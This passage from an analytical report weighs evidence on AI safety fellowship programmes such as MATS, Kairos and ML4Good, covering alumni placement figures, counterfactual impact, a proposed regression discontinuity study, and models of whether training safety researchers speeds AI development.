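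The results after the 2024 extension were less encouraging. MATS contacted 36 people about five months after the extension ended, and 18 replied. Eleven worked full time on AI safety, often as independent researchers, and three had no job. Most had hoped to join a frontier developer, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. It called the unemployment a partial failure in how it prepares people to leave the programme. A 2025 survey drew 123 replies. According to an unsigned analysis of data from MATS (2026), the respondents were mostly engaged and successful, so the results are an upper limit.

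Rather than rely on a survey, Kairos had an AI agent search for everyone who had been through its programmes. Staff then checked each person who seemed to have a full-time job in AI safety, and found around 80 at organisations that met their standards. Kairos calls this count conservative, and it may be, because a search misses people whose jobs aren't listed online. But Kairos doesn't say how many people it searched for, so the 80 could be a large or small share of its alumni.

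Kairos believes its programmes were the main cause of a large fraction of these careers. Its reasons are that it takes people at an early stage, that many of the 80 had been through no other AI safety programme, and that it surveys participants before and after. The second reason is the strongest, since it rules out the most obvious alternative, another programme, for those people. They could still have been influenced by a friend, a book or the news. Kairos admits that it is hard to be sure, and describes the whole exercise as shallow.

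The audit prompted one programme, ML4Good, to publish an assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding. According to its staff, the assessment includes a response rate, an estimate for people who didn't reply, the full cost per outcome and the main caveats. They had chosen their measures before surveying alumni, though not before the bootcamps. They had no comparison group but said they would aim to follow up rejected applicants from the next round.

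### The person and the post

Even a reliable count of people who entered the field because of a programme would overstate what the field gained. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds something only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer would not have found someone equally good.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme places 100 people. Without it, 60% of them would not have entered the field, and 30% of the posts would have gone to someone worse or stayed empty. If the two are independent, both are true of 60% × 30% = 18% of placements. A placement rate can therefore greatly overstate a programme's effect.

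| | Employer would have hired someone as good | Employer would not have |
|---|---|---|
| Person would have entered anyway | 28 | 12 |
| Person would not have entered | 42 | 18 |

Of the 60 people the programme brought into the field, 42 took jobs that equally good people would otherwise have had, so the net gain is 18. The gain would be larger if the people they displaced found other safety jobs, but those people might displace somebody else in turn.

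People who needed a programme to get in may well be easier to replace, since they could be weaker candidates on average. The gain could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 30 hard-to-fill posts went to people who needed the programme, to 30, if all of them did.

Programmes have asked participants whether they would have entered the field anyway, but Thomas-Walters found none that had published anything about who would otherwise have filled their posts. The closest example she knew of came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where its headhunters had helped an organisation hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

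This is a pity, because the answer probably varies a lot between jobs. Hazell says important institutions "ruthlessly compete" for a small pool of people who are qualified, productive and familiar with the field, and regularly ask him for names. The 30% figure might be much too low for those people. But if Kairos is right that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, 30% is too high for most junior research posts. A programme that places people in those posts could have a high placement rate but still add very little.

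The calculation also assumes that the post already exists, but some alumni create new posts and so displace nobody. One respondent to the MATS survey wrote that Apollo Research, which now employs safety researchers, would not exist without MATS. The founder of another research group, Timaeus, thought its ideas would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. Founders like these could be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements. However, more than one programme can claim them. AI Safety Camp's list of alumni careers includes two founders of Apollo and four of its staff.

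Employers could settle much of the question of whether the programmes change what people do. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make a job offer, who else reached the final round and what the organisation would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. She would also like to know how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them and why searches fail, and has invited employers to share such data.

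### Comparing those who just got in with those who just missed

For the question about the person, Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity study. The idea is that applicants just above a cut-off score and those just below it are nearly the same, except that the first lot got a place. A large difference in what they do later is then probably due to the programme. Researchers have used this design on early-career science grants and on a start-up accelerator. It would work roughly like this:

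1. Decide in advance what counts as success. She suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
2. Take the scores from past application rounds, after getting applicants' consent or establishing another legal basis for using them, and replace names with codes.
3. Look up what people on both sides of the cut-off are doing now, using LinkedIn and conference proceedings. Ideally the person who does this doesn't know who got in.
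4. Plot the share who succeeded against the application score, draw a line through the results on each side, and measure the jump at the cut-off.

Suppose a programme accepts everyone who scores at least 70, and 50% of those who scored 70 to 72 later work in AI safety, compared with 38% of those who scored 67 to 69. Some of this 12-point gap would exist without the programme, because people with higher scores are generally more likely to enter the field anyway. Fitting a separate trend line to the results on each side of the cut-off corrects for that. If the lines reach the cut-off at 48% and 40%, about eight of every 100 people accepted near the cut-off work in AI safety because of the programme.

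Some evidence suggests that applicants near the admission cutoff are alike. A senior researcher once rated 60 junior ones for promise and rated them again later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings often moved by more than a point out of ten. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". In the unsigned analysis of MATS selection data (2026), everything in an application together explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows.

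Most programmes are too small for this kind of comparison. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, and ARENA about 30. For its summer 2026 round, MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. If around half of such people end up in AI safety, a simple comparison of the two groups would have a four in five chance of detecting the programme's effect only if that effect was about 22 percentage points or more. Detecting a nine-point effect would take roughly 500 people in each group, and the regression version would take more.

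Thomas-Walters agrees, and would combine data from several programmes and years. That would give a better estimate of the programmes' overall effect, but a worse one for any single programme. One commenter worried that a small study would find no clear effect and that people would conclude the programmes don't work. Another replied that this would be a misreading, and that funders can still learn from weak evidence. They can, but the field has gone so long without a comparison group that people may not read the first study with one very carefully.

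A person who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good said that a bootcamp of 15 is mostly for the best three, who may well achieve more than the other 12 combined. A study comparing the fifteenth and sixteenth applicants, the last admitted and the first rejected, would provide no evidence about those three. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding people are the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make most of its difference to applicants near the cutoff.

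Both could be right, because a programme might change few outstanding careers and still do most of its good through them. Her design can't settle that, or whether the programme should exist. It would show a funder whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, which is useful to know when funders are expanding so many programmes.

The same person from ML4Good objected that its cut-off isn't arbitrary, because it doesn't always fill a fixed number of places. If only 15 of 100 applicants meet its standard, it takes 15, even if it could have taken 25. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a fixed standard is still a cut-off, and the commenter expected little difference between the people on either side of it.

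MATS is harder to evaluate because its mentors make their own choices and no single score decides who gets in. On its technical track, a score did decide which 600 or so applicants reached the last stage. But mentors almost never picked those who had only just reached it, so almost nobody on either side of the cutoff got in, and comparing the two sides would reveal little. The waiting list would be a better place to make the comparison. Scores can also hide disagreement. A commenter who had hired technical staff in industry described a hiring round that failed because the interviewers used the same labels to score different things.

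Applicants who narrowly miss a place may still get training later or elsewhere. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of applicants for the summer 2026 round had applied before. Others presumably go to a different fellowship. Comparing near misses with participants would then measure MATS against the next-best programme instead of against no programme, and if all the programmes were equally good, each would look useless. Rejection might also put some people off the field, which would make a programme look better than it is. Researchers could record what else applicants did, but would struggle to separate these effects completely.

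Some critics wanted to go further than Thomas-Walters. One, with a background in global health, suggested that MATS hold a lottery among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that there may be only a few years until AGI, so every round matters, and that slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. Those mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them accept a lottery. He added that the most important results, such as new organisations, take another 6 to 18 months to appear.

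These are good reasons not to hold a lottery, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, they don't apply to her proposal, which uses old applications and changes nothing for current fellows or mentors. The people who applied in 2023 have had three years to find jobs. If time is short, it also matters more that programmes stop doing what doesn't work.

A stronger version of the objection is that the findings would be out of date. In a discussion called *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel argued that AI changes so quickly that cost-effectiveness estimates are less useful than in global health. BlueDot says its courses are now far better than in 2022, and a study of that year's students would evaluate a course that no longer exists. Still, programmes use the careers of their early alumni to attract donors and applicants, so those careers are worth checking.

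The global health commenter had a different reservation about using old data, which was that a programme could quietly run the analysis itself and hand over its records only if it liked the result. Publishing the definitions and method before anybody sees the data would help, as would a promise to publish the result whatever it is. Talent Commons, the database of participants and applicants that Kairos is building, could make such studies much easier. Kairos mentions tracking the impact of programmes as one possible use.

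### Speed and screening

Kidd's main defence of MATS is that critics judge it by the wrong aim. He says the programme aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as quickly as possible, and that many of them would have got there eventually. That is why it picks the strongest applicants. He assumes that anyone with a better option, such as an immediate job at Redwood or METR, would take it. In a comment on Arb's report, he said the alternative to MATS was for junior researchers to move to a research hub on a grant and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

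Getting people to start work sooner can matter a good deal if time is short. Suppose BlueDot's 2022 students had only three useful years each. The 20 it says it redirected would contribute 60 years of work. If it also led the other 85 to start six months sooner, that would add 42.5 years, over two-thirds as much. With careers of 20 years, the redirected students would contribute 400 years, while the earlier starts would still add only 42.5.

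The six-month figure is a guess, however, and published evidence on speed is limited. In the MATS survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. Many of the rest thought there might have been no publication to bring forward. Thomas-Walters noted that speed is easier to study than Kidd's defence suggests, because researchers can measure how long accepted applicants and near misses take to find their first job. Arriving early helps the field only if no equally good candidate would have done the work in the meantime.

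Credit for speeding people up is also hard to divide between programmes. Kidd suggested judging each programme by how well it does its own part, which for MATS and AI Safety Camp would mean making people who understand the problem able to work on it. Linsefors rejected the idea that the programmes form a pipeline, because people's paths are much messier. One alumnus described leaving a job for AI Safety Camp, taking an introductory course at the same time and then going through MATS, so three programmes could be credited with speeding him up.

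The other defence is that programmes save employers work. Employers can treat a place on a competitive fellowship as a sign that somebody has already checked the candidate, much as they treat a degree from a famous university. A programme could then be useful even if it taught nothing and every participant would have found a job anyway. Thomas-Walters accepted this, and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person themselves.

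The MATS selection data give this defence some support. In three rounds, applicants' coding test scores helped predict whether they got in but not how highly their mentors rated them afterwards. If application forms and tests reveal so little about ability, watching someone work for 12 weeks may be one of the few ways to judge it. Mentors' ratings are imperfect too, because their scores for separate qualities mostly reflect a single overall impression.

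Screening is different from training, though, and donors could fund it in other ways, such as the four-week trials that some employers want. A 12-week fellowship costs much more per person, so to be worth the money it must also teach something, or reveal much about participants that a four-week trial would not.

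## Where former participants work, and whether that speeds up AI

Nobody has measured how many careers the programmes changed, but finding out where participants went is easier. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay compiled 647 profiles of current and former participants in at least one of nine fellowships. He chose programmes that he thought could lead straight into a job, and admits that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. Most of the nine train researchers, while Talos and the Tarbell fellowship for journalists who cover AI focus more on placing people in jobs.

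| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

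The rows add up to 665, presumably because some people did two of the nine fellowships. At least one other fellowship appeared in the records of 139 people, or 21.5%, and 72 people, or one in nine, had done another one afterwards. Clay thought this looked inefficient, since none of the nine is meant to be much more senior than the rest. A commenter replied that a fellowship in effect provides money and a mentor during a career change, which takes some people three months and others six. That seems a fair explanation for the one in nine, though the true share is probably higher because current participants haven't had time to do another.

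Clay also inferred from the 12.4% that the fellowships mostly recruit people who have not done one before. This is doubtful because, as he notes, he found only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he suspects that they often leave out the less competitive programmes. Someone who went from SPAR to MATS, for example, may list only MATS. Even so, he found 13 direct moves between those two, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA.

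About 80% of the people in the dataset were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Clay produced these figures quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted. When a reader was surprised by the high share, Clay said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He asks people to treat the result as a rough indication.

One commenter asked how many fellows work for frontier developers, at which companies and in which roles, and called this the biggest unanswered question. Clay answered that his estimate had been 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team, and offered to look again. The estimate therefore omits the people whom supporters and critics disagree about. It also doesn't show whether the 30 are training larger models or working in areas such as security, policy or recruitment,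 and a job title such as "member of technical staff" would not settle this.

### Where the MATS figures come from

People who argue about MATS usually quote two figures, 80% of alumni working in safety and 10% in capabilities. Michael Dickens cited these figures when he told Julian Hazell that the return on training was probably still positive. Ryan Kidd has made the same claim as a ratio of 8 to 1 and attributed it to "longitudinal" career data, meaning that MATS follows its alumni over time.

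In its 2025 call for applications, MATS also wrote that 80% of the alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. The call does not include the method used to count them or mention capabilities work. Its 10% figure is the share of alumni who had co-founded AI safety or security start-ups, which readers could easily mistake for the share working on capabilities.

The group that the 80% describes has also changed. In January 2026 Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) that 80% of all 446 past fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. The MATS call for summer 2026 also dropped the cut-off date and gave the figure as "about 80% of alumni". This matters because about three-quarters of fellows stay on for the extension (75 of 98 in one recent round). If MATS counts them as working on safety, each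 new round raises the share before its fellows have had to find work elsewhere.

"Permanent jobs" is also a generous description, because Kidd went on to say that some of these people are independent researchers living on grants. One of the two funders he named, the Long-Term Future Fund, has since closed. Among the 18 people who answered MATS after the 2024 extension, six were doing independent research, four were studying for a PhD and one worked at a technical safety organisation. The group is small, but it shows that a single percentage for "working on safety" can combine independent researchers, students and employees.

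In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, a similar share worked on safety (78%, counting independent researchers), but only one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) worked on capabilities. The ratio of safety to capabilities was about 56 to 1, seven times the ratio Kidd now gives.

Part of the difference may come from who replied. Someone who has left for capabilities work has little reason to fill in a questionnaire from a safety programme. If 10% of alumni were already in such work in 2024, that would have been about 16 people, one of whom replied. The other 15 would have made up 18% of those who didn't reply, which is quite possible. Following people's careers doesn't depend on their replies, so it should find more such people. But the later figure also covers more rounds, and the early alumni have had longer to change jobs. Separating these explanations would require the dates on which people moved.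 Until somebody publishes those, 8 to 1 is the better figure to use, because it is less favourable to the organisation that supplied it and probably misses fewer people.

The "frontier lab" column in the unsigned analysis of a 2025 MATS survey should not be used as evidence of the share of alumni whom developers employ. Its figures range from 50% to 100% across rounds. In the latest round, all 18 respondents fall under "frontier lab" and 94% also fall under "AI safety org", and the analysis does not define either heading.

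### One job, two verdicts

MATS's 2025 call lists some of the places where its alumni work on safety: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Britain's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND, Redwood, METR and Apollo. MATS regards all of these placements as successes, but for Holly Elmore, who told people at frontier developers to quit, those at the first three count against the programme.

Dickens's figures allow a rough test of how much this matters. He estimated that 27% of alumni work at AI companies. The table applies his percentages to 100 alumni and leaves out the ten who do neither safety nor capabilities work.

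| What counts as harm | Helping | Harming | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities work only | 80 | 10 | 8 to 1 |
| Any job at an AI company, if all ten capabilities staff work at one | 63 | 27 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Any job at an AI company, plus ten capabilities staff who work elsewhere | 53 | 37 | 1.4 to 1 |

The same hundred careers can give a ratio of 8 to 1 if they are judged by what each person works on, or 1.4 to 1 if they are judged by employer. The harsher counts probably go too far even by Elmore's standards, because "AI companies" may include small firms that sell safety tools. Still, better data will not settle the disagreement between people who object to the employer and people who ask only what the employee works on.

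It is also difficult to classify what somebody works on. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". He could imagine safety research with no effect on capabilities only in a sealed laboratory with enormous resources and a perfectly loyal staff. He was undecided, at 50-50, about training models with human feedback, the best-known case of a safety technique that made products useful. He thought somebody else would soon have developed it anyway. Even if that had taken a year or two longer, he said, the safety field was then too small to have achieved much with the extra time.

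Kidd also said he thinks the field now spends most of its resources on a plan to build an AI system that speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research, and then let it do much of the work. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, said this sounded uncomfortably close to AI that improves itself. A fellow who works on such a system is counted as a safety researcher, but that label depends on a guess about which kind of research the system will help more.

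One commenter on Asya Bergal's post on capacity-building suggested a stricter standard, which would count people as capabilities staff if they work on methods that speed up AI and control today's models but will fail on much more capable ones. The commenter had once believed the most extreme version of this argument but no longer did. The distinction is sensible, but nobody can apply it to a list of alumni today because it depends on how the methods perform on models that don't exist yet.

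### The developers' pull

More alumni are likely to face this choice. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Kidd estimated that a junior engineer who joins a frontier developer can expect about $350,000 a year, and said that safety staff there are paid at the same rates as other staff. By his account, FAR AI, a non-profit, pays its research scientists about $100,000 to $170,000, though METR offers over $300,000 for most posts. He also said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year, while FAR AI was doubling. These are one well-connected person's recollections, but if they are roughly right, developers will take a growing share of the people whom programmes train for technical work, unless non-profits and governments hire faster.

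Kidd doubts that everyone needs to work at a frontier lab. He thinks people can do excellent interpretability research on openly available models a little behind the frontier, and that MATS fellows regularly do. Research on how a weaker system can supervise a stronger one is harder to do outside the labs, because some of the worrying behaviour may appear only in the newest models. A fellow's choice of subject may therefore determine where they work, and a programme's choice of mentors could influence where its alumni end up.

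Developers have also started to train people themselves. Anthropic runs a fellowship, and OpenAI has one for safety research. Kidd guessed that Anthropic's accepts about 2% of applicants, compared with 4% or 5% of those who fill in MATS's first form. An independent fellowship can send its alumni anywhere, but a developer that runs its own gets several months to watch possible employees at work. The share of fellows it later hires is therefore the most useful number for comparing its programme with MATS. If half the fellows joined the developer's safety team, the company could reasonably call that a success, while Elmore would call it recruitment for an AI company under another name. It would also matter where the other half went, because any who left for non-profits and governments might later test or regulate the products of the developer that paid to train them.

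The two kinds of fellowship overlap. In one MATS stream, MATS pays the stipends, but Anthropic researchers pitch the projects and supervise the work. A critic counting the people developers train should probably include that stream.

### Two models with opposite answers

Even if everyone agreed on who does safety work and who does capabilities work, they could still disagree about whether training more safety researchers slows AI development, speeds it up or makes no difference.

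Another commenter on Bergal's post used invented numbers to argue that a programme can be worthwhile even if some of its participants go into capabilities research. In the example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. A programme trains 1,000 people, and half go into each field, a far worse record than MATS reports. Capabilities research grows by 5% to 10,500 people and safety research by 50% to 1,500, so the ratio falls from ten to one to seven to one. In this model, each new safety researcher makes more difference because safety researchers are scarcer.

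A commenter took the opposite view in a discussion under Kairos's announcement of its $50 million grant. A reader had asked how Kairos would make sure the people it trains don't help AI companies move faster. The commenter, who runs a university AI safety group, replied that Kairos screens applicants for whether they care about the outcome, helps them think about whether to work at a developer, and also supports people in policy. The commenter added that safety is so neglected that training one capabilities researcher for each safety researcher would probably still be worth it.

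The reader thought this missed the point. Suppose AI progress at its current speed needs one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers, and companies can always find more capabilities researchers because the jobs pay so well. In this bottleneck model, a shortage of safety researchers to make the systems behave as intended limits progress, so each one a programme supplies lets companies put nine more capabilities researchers to work.

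Both models can use the same numbers. With 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, the bottleneck model implies that only 9,000 of the capabilities researchers contribute to progress. If 500 people join each side, the 1,500 safety researchers can support up to 13,500 capabilities researchers, so all 10,500 contribute and progress is 17% faster. If high salaries then attract another 3,000 capabilities researchers, progress is 50% faster than at the start.

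To compare the results, suppose that dangerous AI is five years away at the present pace, and that the new people all start work at once.

| Assumption | Time until dangerous AI | Safety work done by then, in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| The programme trains nobody | 5 years | 5,000 |
| Scarcity model, 500 join each side | 4.8 years | 7,140 |
| Bottleneck model, 500 join each side | 4.3 years | 6,430 |
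| Bottleneck model, and companies hire up to the new limit | 3.3 years | 5,000 |

In the scarcity model, the world loses about three months and gains 43% more safety work, which looks like a good trade. In the last row, it loses 20 months and gains no extra safety work, because the shorter time exactly offsets the larger safety workforce. Yet the ratio in that row improves from ten to one to nine to one, so anyone who judged the programme by the ratio alone would think it had helped.

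The third row shows that a bottleneck alone is not enough to make training harmful. Progress speeds up, but the world still gets 29% more safety work before the danger arrives. The bad result also requires companies to hire thousands more capabilities researchers as soon as there are safety researchers to support them. Much of the argument therefore depends on the reader's remark about large salaries.

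If both assumptions hold, a better placement record makes things worse. If all 1,000 trainees had gone into safety, companies could have employed 18,000 capabilities researchers and reached dangerous AI in two and a half years. The 8 to 1 ratio that supporters cite as reassurance is therefore the reason to worry in the bottleneck model. The model also assumes that the companies can use what the safety researchers produce. A fellow who drafts regulations for a government removes no bottleneck, and a researcher at a non-profit removes one only if a developer adopts the results. Clay's finding that most of those still in the field work at non-profits is therefore somewhat reassuring, though anyone can use published research.

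### Kidd's break-even ratio

In the discussion of Bergal's post, Kidd estimated that a programme would probably break even, doing as much good as harm, if it produced one typical safety researcher for every 100 typical capabilities researchers, though he wrote that one to ten "isn't crazy" either. He puts MATS's actual ratio at eight safety researchers to one capabilities researcher, which would be 800 times better than break-even on his preferred estimate and 80 times better on the more cautious one.

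The estimate is a judgement, and Kidd did not present it as a measurement. The scarcity model gives one to ten because, if there are already ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, adding more of both in that proportion leaves the ratio unchanged. The model would give one to 100 only if there were already 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, or if each new safety researcher mattered ten times as much as the simple ratio implies. Either might be true. The estimate concerns the median researcher, so it leaves out the rare person whose idea makes every other researcher's work more valuable.

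If Kidd is even roughly right, the dispute over classification hardly matters, because the harshest count above, 1.4 to 1, is still 14 times better than Kidd's break-even ratio of one to ten. If the bottleneck model is right, there is no break-even ratio, because extra capabilities researchers have no effect until safety researchers arrive to support them. Better career data would therefore not resolve most of this disagreement.

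### What would tell the models apart

The most direct evidence would be the time between the end of an AI system's training and its release. If the bottleneck model is right, misbehaviour is sometimes the only thing delaying a release, and a larger safety team should shorten the delay. If the scarcity model is right, a larger safety team should make no difference to the delay, or lengthen it by finding more problems. To test this, a researcher would need the companies' records of when each system finished training, when they released it and how many people worked on its safety in between.

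Hiring patterns could also help test the two models. If the bottleneck model is right and the limit is nine capabilities researchers per safety researcher, a developer that adds ten safety researchers should soon add about 90 capabilities researchers. The scarcity model implies no such link. However, fast-growing companies hire for all roles at once, so both numbers could rise simply because of new investment. A sudden loss of safety staff would be more informative. If many left a developer within a few months and its releases continued as before, the bottleneck model would look much weaker, at least for that company.

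Pay is harder to interpret. Kidd says developers pay safety staff the same as everyone else. Equal pay would make sense if safety work helps to sell products, but also if a company sincerely wants to avoid a catastrophe, or if it wants a good name and has to match its rivals' offers.

The bottleneck model may also apply to research that helps to sell a product, such as training on human feedback, but not to tests that delay a release. Programmes could ask alumni whether their work in the past year had mostly helped a system to ship, delayed it or done neither. The answers would be subjective, but they would be better evidence of whether alumni speed up AI than a count of people "working in AI safety".

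The reader who proposed the bottleneck model asked for a reliable programme to encourage people to leave jobs where they think they are making things worse, but was not sure the field had a good record of doing that. Fellowships now pay people for months while they move into AI safety work, and a similar stipend for people who want to leave an AI developer would cost no more per head. It would also show how many of them want to leave.
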